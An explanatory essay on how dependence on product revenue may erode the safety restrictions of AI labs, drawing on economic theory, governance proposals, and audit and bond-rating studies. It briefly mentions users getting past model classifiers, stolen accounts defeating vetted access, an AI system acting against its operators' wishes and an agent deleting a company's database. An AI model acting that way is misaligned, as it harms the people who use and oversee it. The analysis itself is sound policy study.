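# When safety-focused AI projects fund themselves by selling their own products

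## How safety-focused AI projects come to sell what they build

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) started with the aim of making the technology less dangerous. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. Both now develop and sell access to some of the most capable AI models in the world.

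Safety-focused AI companies consider some of what they build too dangerous to give to everyone, since a user might use it to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A restricted system is an AI model or other technology whose owner limits access for such reasons. The owner may still sell derived products, which are things made from the restricted system, such as the same model with added protections, a smaller model, or a drug that the model designed.

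A laboratory might train a model that can help an amateur with a dangerous virus, keep the full version in-house, and sell a version that refuses such requests. The sales would pay for another year of safety research, but they would also give the laboratory a reason to want fewer refusals and a lower estimate of the danger. This might weaken the restrictions, since money could change both how much risk a project accepts and what it tells outsiders.

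Developers already sell under this kind of doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. (Safeguards are measures that limit what users can do with a system, including training, filters, monitoring and access rules.) Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year, but most risk management remains voluntary, so the company that earns the revenue usually also decides what is safe enough to sell.

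### Where the money comes from

OpenAI did not set out to sell anything. Its 2015 statement of purpose, quoted in Tech Brew (2019) when the company changed course, promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, donors gave $137 million, a third of it from Elon Musk, and cloud companies added roughly $50 million in credits and discounts. By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need on the order of $10 billion, about 73 times what donors had given, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI explains that the most advanced models kept needing more computing power and that donations could not supply the capital.

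Costs have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's computing bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for the company's first public share sale. At that rate, OpenAI's $137 million would pay for a little over two days of computing.

Gifts probably leave a project freer than any other funding, but they are far too small to pay for building the most advanced models. A group that studied small models, or other people's, would need much less money, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* calls for a wide range of public and private actors to support safety research. A safety-focused project needs this much revenue because it has decided that it must build frontier models itself. The usual defence of that decision is that the worst dangers appear first in the most capable models, so researchers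 need those models to study the dangers. Anyone who rejects this defence will see the commercial pressure as self-inflicted.

Governments could in principle pay on the necessary scale. Forethought, a research organisation, expects the largest training run (the computation that produces a new model) to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says that investing that much in a single project might be politically quite difficult. State money would free a project from having to please customers, but the state would in effect become the customer, and it would have an interest in military uses that the project might prefer to withhold.

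Investors have supplied the largest sums so far. Anthropic raised $65 billion from them in May 2026. In November it closed its public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total, and it sold further shares privately. Investors' money can fund a project for years before it sells anything, and the founders of Safe Superintelligence planned in 2024 to work that way. But investors expect a return, which eventually has to come from products. Some companies have a legal form that weakens investors' claim to a return without removing it. OpenAI's *Our structure* and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both describe public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

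That leaves selling products and services. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and more than two dollars two quarters later. No single donor or ministry can cut off this revenue, but much of it depends on a few companies. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of all revenue passed through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users.

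Nolan also reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On the first half's revenue alone, that would be $0.8 to $1.1 billion. The estimate indicates how much revenue Anthropic stands to lose by enforcing its policies, but it is little guide to harm, because a breach need not involve any danger.

A project's commercial dependence is the degree to which it needs product revenue to continue its work. Anthropic's looks modest relative to its current bills, but greater relative to its contracts. Before the November share sale, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for more than five years of computing at the second-quarter rate. But Tully counts $630 billion in agreements for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The cash would cover little more than a quarter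 of that fixed part, or just under half with all the money from the November offering added. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives higher figures, $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in commitments, but the comparison is much the same. A company in this position has enough money to withdraw a product for a quarter or two, but would find it much harder to withdraw one permanently.

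A project that loosens its restrictions may earn more from customers but find it harder to keep the people who build its product. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, and the company warns investors in its prospectus that staff may leave if they feel it is not living up to its values.

### What a project can sell

The most common derived product is the full model behind filters. Buyers use the restricted system itself, or a closely related model, through safeguards. These often include a classifier, a smaller automated system that detects possibly dangerous requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. Anthropic's public Fable model, the counterpart of its restricted Mythos, is one example. The model keeps all its dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use them. The classifier will sometimes block harmless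 requests (false positives) and let harmful ones through (false negatives). A company that listens to its customers will hear mostly about false positives, because paying customers complain about them, while false negatives may go unnoticed for a long time.

A developer can limit misuse by selling a smaller or less capable version of its restricted model, since a buyer who strips off the safeguards gets only what that version can do. This protection has two limits. First, many abilities are dual-use. Thieves can exploit software flaws with the same skill that engineers use to find and repair them, and a version without that skill may not sell. Second, the developer may define the product by how far it trails the best model rather than by what it can do. If each new restricted system outdoes the last, next year's weaker version may then match the system that the developer judged too dangerous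 this year, without anyone deciding to lower a standard.

Vetted access, also called trusted access, gives approved users a system with fewer safeguards than the public version. A hospital laboratory or a network security team may have good reason to ask questions that a public filter would block. Protection then depends on who is approved and how good their own security is, since anyone who steals a user's password gets the same access. Selling to more customers raises revenue but also increases the number of accounts that could be stolen.

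The most closed option is to sell only the outputs. The project's staff run the system and give the buyer a result, such as a repaired program or a drug design, so the buyer never sends the model a request. This makes misuse by strangers much harder, though a client could still commission something harmful by disguising its purpose. The approach earns money slowly, at least with medicines, which need years of trials before they can be sold. It also does nothing about dangers inside the project. Spies can steal the model from the project's computers whether or not customers can reach it, and a system that acts against its operators' wishes has the same opportunity to do so on in-house work.

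### International projects that would pay their way

Two proposals would change how AGI development is organised while keeping it commercial. The first is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the first agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid usage charges in exchange for satellite service and a return on their investment. The network reached every continent by 1969. Intelsat held a near-monopoly for over a decade, then lost business to domestic and regional satellites and later to fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

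Forethought's 2026 plan, which it presents as tentative, applies the scheme to AI. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do it inside. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members together 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train such models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to finance successive training runs. Countries that follow the rules would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and the right to trade in products made with AI. So the plan includes derived products from the start, and it depends on profits large enough to keep attracting investors. The ban on outside training protects those profits and removes rivals that would otherwise sell whatever the project held back.

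Decisions to deploy a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. This would restrain deployment, but votes would depend on equity, so every government voting on a release would also profit from it, a conflict of interest that could bias its judgement. Governments also have a stake in safety, since their own citizens would suffer in a disaster, and that may matter more to them than the dividends. Intelsat's history offers little evidence on this, because selling a communications satellite too early endangered hardly anyone.

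In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model closer to present practice. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy their shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and does not claim to be strongly convinced of it. He assumes that profit will drive the companies to a significant degree and that the chance to share in it will give rival countries a reason to invest instead of racing. A public benefit charter would give directors more freedom to sacrifice profit for other goals. But Bostrom concedes that if there are several companies in the market, when one holds back, another may simply do what it declined to do.

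Forethought's proposal gives shareholders the power to stop a sale, while Bostrom's gives it mostly to a government outside the company, which could forbid a sale however much the company needed the money. Bostrom's proposal looks more feasible. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates today's AI companies' willingness to accept an Intelsat-style project, like Forethought's, as low, and their willingness to accept Bostrom's open investment model as medium or somewhat better.

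### Telling erosion from refinement

Restrictions change all the time, and loosening one does not always increase risk. Here, "erosion" means loosening that raises the risk a project accepts, and "refinement" means loosening that removes needless blocks without raising that risk.

Improving a classifier and making it less sensitive can look the same to customers. In an invented example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier stops 95 of those but also blocks 20,000 harmless requests, which makes customers unhappy. The developer could train a better classifier that still stops 95 harmful requests but blocks only 5,000 harmless ones. Or it could make the old classifier less sensitive, so that it also blocks only 5,000 harmless requests but stops just 80 harmful ones. Customers see the same improvement either way, but the less sensitive classifier lets through 20 harmful requests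 instead of five. Growth also increases the number that get through. If sales rise tenfold and the mix of requests stays the same, the better classifier lets through 50 harmful requests without any change to its settings.

Outsiders rarely see numbers like these. They can still follow four things over time:

- The risk threshold, which is the level of estimated danger at which a project must add protections, limit access or stop. A project can raise it openly. It can also leave the wording alone and change the test that decides whether a model has reached it.
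- What the safeguards block, including the harmful requests they miss.
- Who has access, and with which safeguards switched off.
- What the project discloses about its methods, results, risks and funding.

The other three depend heavily on the last, since most of what outsiders know about thresholds and filters comes from the developer. Timing also helps, but it isn't conclusive. A threshold change a week before a product launch looks suspicious, but new evidence or a competitor's release could also explain it.

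### What other fields can add

AI companies have sold derived products for only a few years, and there are not many of them. Older fields have longer records.

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether their drugs reach the market. Other bodies pay for trials too, so researchers can compare the two groups and look for a sponsorship effect, the difference in a study's reported result that comes from who paid for it. No other comparison with AI projects offers so many cases. The comparison is weakest on oversight, since regulators examine a drug before it goes on sale. A drug's side effects also mainly harm the people who take it, whereas a misused AI model could harm people who never bought it.

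Universities resemble the AI projects in their purpose. They exist for research and teaching, but many now also earn money by licensing discoveries or working for companies. Their records can therefore show whether commercial ties change what scientists publish and share. However, few universities would close if their licensing income stopped, and most of their discoveries are not dangerous.

Laboratories that work on dual-use technology are the closest comparison in terms of danger, because some have held dangerous materials or knowledge and sold products derived from them. There are few such cases, and parts of them are secret. AI models are also harder to guard than flasks, which can be counted and locked up, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Civil and military uses are also easier to separate in some technologies than in others. Forethought notes that armed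 forces set up their own classified satellites alongside Intelsat's, and that American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems. An AI developer cannot always separate uses this way, because the ability it sells may be the one it considers dangerous.

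## What economic theory predicts about revenue and restrictions

A project that sells a derived product has to both earn money and prevent harm. It can measure its revenue every day, but the harm may be so rare that nobody knows for years whether the safeguards work. Economists have studied similar combinations of easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure work in schools, factories and hospitals. Their models suggest when the pursuit of revenue will draw effort away from preventing harm.

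### Paying for what an employer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers more when their pupils get better test scores. Supporters thought the plan would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and writing.

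In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker can shift effort freely between two tasks, so each hour goes to whichever pays more. An employer who wants effort on both must therefore reward them equally. If the employer cannot measure one task, and so cannot reward it, the other must go unrewarded too. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes over details. If the job is worthless without care, even a small bonus for punctuality does damage, because the builder puts all the effort into finishing on time. A fixed wage works better, as long as the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

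For a project that sells access to a restricted system, revenue corresponds to the test score. Customers pay for the requests the system answers, not for the attacks its restrictions prevent. The project cannot get a fixed wage from the market, but its leaders can decide how much the pay of the people who set the filters depends on sales. They could pay those people salaries that do not vary with sales. Giving them shares in the company would partly restore that link, since sales raise the value of the shares.

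Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then pay strong bonuses for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the other tasks. A developer could apply this by keeping its sales team out of decisions about safeguards. Employers can also forbid side activities. The harder a worker's main job is to measure, the more of these the employer should rule out, including some valuable ones that would tempt the worker to spend too much time on them. By the same logic, a safety-focused project might do best to give up a product altogether, even if selling a little of it would do more good than harm.

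Better measurement of safety would help only if the measure is hard to fake. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A developer that wins customers with good safety scores has a similar reason to train its models for the test, or to publish only favorable results.

The prediction reverses when work on one task makes the other easier. If teachers find it easier to teach reasoning while they are teaching the basics, the school should pay a larger bonus for test scores, because the bonus improves the teaching of both. Much of the case for selling products depends on whether commercial work helps safety work in this way, which is an empirical question.

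### What non-profit status can promise

Many safety-focused projects start as non-profits, and one economic theory gives a reason to expect non-profits to behave better than for-profit companies. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed it in 1980, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) still calls it the leading economic theory of why non-profits exist. Buyers often cannot check what they are getting, as when a family chooses a nursing home for a parent, so they cannot rely on a contract. Hansmann called this "contract failure". A non-profit may not hand its profits to the people who control it, so those people gain less from cheating and the family has a reason to trust them.

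*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a founder who takes a customer's money first and then chooses the product's quality, which no court can verify. Cutting corners saves money but hurts the founder in other ways, such as through guilt or lost standing. A for-profit founder keeps the savings as cash, while a non-profit founder can take them only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, which are worth less to the founder than cash. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents in cash, the non-profit founder will spend up to twice as much as a for-profit founder on the last improvement in quality. Customers foresee this and pay more, so even a selfish founder may choose to run a non-profit.

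The argument works less well for dangerous AI because it depends on buyers caring about the hidden quality. A company that buys a coding assistant wants accurate code, and it gains nothing extra if the seller also keeps strangers from making a biological weapon. When buyers don't value the hidden quality, the model predicts that founders will choose for-profit status. Non-profit status would still weaken a founder's interest in money, but only a founder who already cared about safety would accept it.

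Glaeser and Shleifer find that non-profit status becomes less attractive to founders as profits rise, because a founder can enjoy only so much in perks. Founders should therefore most want to change legal form just when their products start to sell. Customers and donors can rely on non-profit status only if the law or the organisation's own rules stop the founder from converting later and keeping the gains.

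In *The Pitfalls of Profits*, Weisbrod (2004) reviews evidence from health care that mostly fits the theory. Non-profit dialysis centres gave patients longer sessions and had lower death rates, even after researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. For-profit nursing homes gave more than four times as many sedatives as church-run homes, although their patients were about equally ill on admission. But non-profit hospitals provided only slightly more free care than for-profit ones. These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the kind of people who choose it. Patients and their families also benefit directly from good care and can complain about bad care, which people who are not an AI company's customers often cannot do.

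*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the theory. It concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the usual comparison between what non-profit and for-profit managers gain by cheating. Doubt is plausible even within Glaeser and Shleifer's approach, because fear of losing future customers is one of the main reasons to be honest, and a manager who cares less about money has less of that fear.

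Donations have a clearer effect in their model. As a non-profit gets richer, additional perks matter less to its founder, so a gift makes cutting corners less tempting. Donors know this, and in the model they give one dollar less for every dollar of other income. A project that starts selling products may therefore lose donations and end up with little more money than before. But other income also makes cutting corners less tempting, provided the project does not have to lower its standards to earn it.

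### Selling one thing to pay for another

The economist Weisbrod studied non-profits that sell goods to fund a mission. American donors had long given a fairly constant 1.8% to 2% of their income, and government grants had levelled off, so non-profits turned to sales. In principle, sales can pay for useful work that no customer would buy. The YMCA, a charity that took in $4.1 billion in 2001, runs well-equipped gyms in wealthy neighbourhoods and says these often subsidise memberships for poorer people. Critics say it has drifted away from the poor neighbourhoods it used to serve.

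Weisbrod worries that once part of an organisation exists to make money, managers may start to judge the rest by what it earns, and that the profitable part takes money and attention the mission needs. Commercial ventures can also damage the organisation's reputation. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse heating pads and humidifiers made by the appliance company Sunbeam. More than 2,700 doctors left in protest, and the association later paid over $10 million to settle Sunbeam's lawsuit for breach of contract. Weisbrod advises non-profits in general to avoid commercial ventures and wants tax law to encourage donations instead. OpenAI found that a frontier developer could not follow this advice.

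Product sales may bring in little profit. *Should nonprofits seek profits?* describes non-profits as often too optimistic about the businesses they plan, partly because their executives tend to confuse revenue with profit. A project whose products only cover their own costs faces commercial pressure but gains no extra money for safety research.

T.J. Zak, who ran an organisation that promoted social enterprise in Pittsburgh, defended commercial non-profits in an exchange with Weisbrod in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Weisbrod Redux*. Worth's *How Non Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* reports research on 14 years of applications to a Canadian funder from non-profits that wanted to earn money from their services. Over time, the applicants learned to tie their sales more closely to their social goals. This is some evidence that mission drift is not inevitable, but evidence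 of what the organisations did would be stronger, since grant applicants have a reason to stress their mission.

### A worked example

Even leaders who stay committed to the mission may accept more risk when they need money. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A project serves a share x of the requests it receives and blocks the rest. It earns r·x in revenue and values each unit of revenue at d, which is higher when the project depends more on the money. Expected harm is k·x², where k is lower when the filters are better. Harm depends on the square of x because the project serves the safest requests first, so each further increase in x adds more harm than the one before.

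The project wants to maximize d·r·x − k·x², where r, the revenue per unit, is 10 throughout. It should raise x until the marginal value of revenue, d·r, equals the marginal harm from serving more requests, 2k·x. The best x is therefore d·r/(2k), capped at 1.

| Situation | Share served (x) | Expected harm | Harm divided by share served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (k = 10, d = 1) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
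| Money grows scarcer (k = 10, d = 1.6) | 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Filters improve (k = 6.25, d = 1) | 0.80 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Filters improve, harm capped at 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Outsiders who see only the share of requests the project serves cannot tell whether it has relaxed its restrictions because money is scarce or improved its filters. That share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in both cases, but harm is 60% higher when money is scarce than when the filters improve.

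Better filters can still lead to more harm. They make each extra request less dangerous, so the project serves more requests, and total harm rises from 2.5 to 4.0. The increase in x from 0.5 to 0.63 counts as refinement because harm stays at or below its old level, and any further increase counts as erosion. A fixed cap on harm would stop the project at 0.63, costing it about a fifth of the revenue it could otherwise earn with the new filters.

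Publishing the rate of harm would only partly help outsiders. They could identify the project that needs money from the last column, since its rate rises from 5 to 8. But when the filters improve, the rate stays at 5 even though total harm goes up, so outsiders also need the total or enough information to calculate it.

The project in this example is honest and counts every unit of harm. A project that wanted the revenue might also persuade itself that its filters had improved when they had not. If it believed k was 6.25 when the true value was still 10, it would serve 0.8 of requests and cause 6.4 units of harm, the same amount as if it had knowingly accepted more risk for money.

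### Competition between AI companies

The worked example has no competitors in it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's does not. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is:

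c = a + b/(f + p^ρ)^β

p is the amount of safety data the provider collects, and f is the amount the firm adds. a is what the firm would still pay if training were perfect, and b measures how much accidents cost when it is not. More data reduces accidents at a rate set by β. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to the firm than data from the firm's own business.

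Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it has no reason to consider their losses. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. But more competition does not always make products safer. Rivalry also reduces profits, and each firm aims for a lower level of safety as more firms join the market.

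The provider tends to spend too little because its training helps every firm at once, but its fees capture only part of the benefit. If it charges by subscription and captures half the benefit, ρ is 0.5, and the firms still do some training themselves, it would collect only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone.

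A safety-focused developer is usually in the provider's position. The firms in Tsoy's model can make up for a provider's neglect by doing their own training, but that is much harder with a restricted system. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it can't stop the provider's other customers from asking how to make a pathogen and has little reason to try.

Tsoy considers only common errors that decline predictably with more data, not catastrophic risks. The finding about competition probably does not extend to catastrophes, because it depends on firms paying for their own accidents. The provider would probably still underinvest, since it would receive even less of the benefit of preventing a disaster that mostly harms people outside its market.

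In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety spending, but a very strict one can cut profits so much that the provider leaves the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall.

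### When revenue gives a reason to be safe

Customers often want safety too. A bank does not want a chatbot that leaks its clients' data, and it may change supplier after a scandal. Glaeser and Shleifer think that reputation and competition are enough to secure good quality for most goods. Courts can add to the pressure by making a project pay for the harm it causes, so that its need for money becomes a reason for caution as well as for selling. If the project in the worked example had to pay for all the harm it caused, in addition to caring about it, it would at first serve 0.25 of requests instead of 0.5. If money then became scarcer, as before, it would serve 0.31, and harm would rise from 0.63 to 0.95 instead of from 2.5 to 6.4.

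These pressures are weakest against the most serious harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a disaster that kills a million people may cost it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. A harm damages the company's reputation only if somebody traces it to the product. Customers notice leaked data and rude answers, but they are unlikely to learn that a stranger got help with a weapon.

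A rule can tie revenue to safety more directly by forbidding sales until certain safeguards exist, an argument Anthropic made for its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In the worked example without a rule, better filters raise the project's revenue minus harm from 2.5 to 4.0, a gain of 1.5. If the project can't sell anything until it has the better filters, they are worth the full 4.0. But the project gains the same 4.0 by convincing whoever applies the rule, often the project itself, that its filters are good enough. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of the test and the independence of the people who run it.

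Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has bet on products that make AI safer. Its products monitor and control AI agents that write code. Apollo used to operate under fiscal sponsorship, with an established charity as its legal home, but it is now a public benefit corporation. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied the announcement, argues that some tools can both reduce the risks of AGI and make a profit.

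Part of the argument is that ordinary customers now face small versions of problems that researchers used to discuss in theory, such as an agent that deletes a company's database. A company that solves these problems for many customers gets data and quick feedback, and some of what it learns should apply to more powerful systems. The market could also become very large. Computer security is about 5% to 10% of the information technology market, and AI safety might reach a similar share. If so, it matters whether the leading companies understand extreme risks. Companies that only want profit might not enter until demand is obvious, which would be too late for dangers that have to be prevented in advance.

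Safety-focused projects also need capital. The post estimates that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and predicts that private investors would supply such sums faster than donors.

Whether revenue helps Apollo's safety work depends mostly on how much of its commercial work carries over to the systems that matter most. If a lot does, revenue helps both jobs, just as a teacher's work on basic skills can make reasoning easier to teach. The post acknowledges that nobody has yet verified this in practice, even for monitoring, its most promising case. It also excludes theoretical research and most work on AI governance, where it argues market feedback would do harm. A company that sells monitoring tools is in an easier position than one that sells a restricted system, because Apollo's customers pay for more protection,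 while a frontier developer's customers mostly pay for more capability.

In an Effective Altruism Forum essay from Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, lead author Carol makes a broader case for companies. Non-profits typically wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds to learn what donors think of them, while a business can hear from its customers within days. This faster feedback helps a company learn whether its tool works, but it is less useful for judging catastrophic risk, because customers can report only whether the product helped them. A grantmaker who replied to the essay thought it understated the drawbacks of companies. If donations to AI safety grow as much as many people expect, this may be an unusually good time to start an ambitious non-profit.

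Supporters of for-profit safety work often acknowledge its dangers. Carol expects an organisation's goals to drift towards whatever its structure rewards. She thinks the legal duties of a public benefit corporation do little to prevent this, although they give directors some protection from investors. The Apollo post calls the danger "getting pulled sideways". In its hypothetical example, a company starts by selling safety tests to AI developers, who will pay more for tests of how capable their models are and for practice environments to train them. The company moves its staff to the better-paid work and ends up helping to make AI more powerful.

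Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it. More revenue means a bigger budget for safety, and building a commercial monitor may teach engineers how to build a better safety monitor. The post accepts that such arguments are sometimes correct, but warns that people can make one for almost any trade of safety for profit, and that motivated reasoning makes it hard to tell good arguments from bad ones.

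People with less at stake may judge better. Glaeser and Shleifer relay the question of why diamond sellers don't become non-profits to reassure customers, and answer that the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is itself a non-profit, presumably so that buyers will not suspect the sellers of corrupting it.

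## Experiments and rule changes that altered who pays the checker

Outside certifiers are rarely independent of the sellers they check, because the company under inspection usually chooses and pays the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market for outside audits that worked differently. To measure how this arrangement affects results, researchers need cases where it changed. Few exist, and in most of them other things changed at the same time.

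### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. For the factories in the experiment, a private firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the firm. The High Court included some protections when it set up the system. For example, an auditing firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors for false reports.

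Regulators, auditors and factory owners nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of them at random for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

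- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

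Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
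| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system appear to have deliberately falsified their readings for airborne particles. They reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers reported 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where an auditor would pick a number to please a client without attracting attention.

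The new system cut the share of false "compliant" readings by 23 percentage points. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, emissions at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. For one common measure of dirty wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 and an average of 191. A plant could therefore pollute much less and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be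 chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest plants made almost all of the improvement, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest readings reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them. More honest reports on an AI model's dangers would probably do little good if nobody could or would stop its sale.

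The experiment cannot show the effect of changing only who pays the auditors, because every plant under the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Auditors paid from a central pool would still want to please the plants if the plants could choose among them. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep inventing numbers.

At least some of the improvement probably came from checking the auditors and rewarding accuracy, and some might have occurred even if the plants had kept paying them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, though the researchers did not randomise the timing. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

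Duflo and colleagues also tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. But they measured it for only two years, and the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. An AI developer that hires outside experts to review its risk reports is much like a plant under the old system. The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI developers, though, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas a second team can remeasure a chimney's output within days.

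### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A general change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' grades, so it would not explain a change in the difference between those grades.

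While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged them too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings cut borrowers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. The journal version by Jiang and colleagues (2012) reports that the increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency earned more from the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

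This comparison comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of who pays, since nobody reassigned or rechecked the analysts. But a change of payer can also change what the checker knows. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and disputes that the higher ratings showed bias. Agencies that charged issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later at the rated companies. The paper proposes that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired, so some of the higher ratings may have been right.

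An agency might both learn more from its clients and rate them a little too generously, and these results do not measure how much of the increase came from each. The concentration in weaker bonds fits either explanation, because private information may matter most when a borrower's prospects are in doubt. The link with fees is easier to explain as a conflict of interest.

Two later studies that Duflo and colleagues cite also point to a conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team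 that issued them. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep hard-to-measure work away from people responsible for sales.

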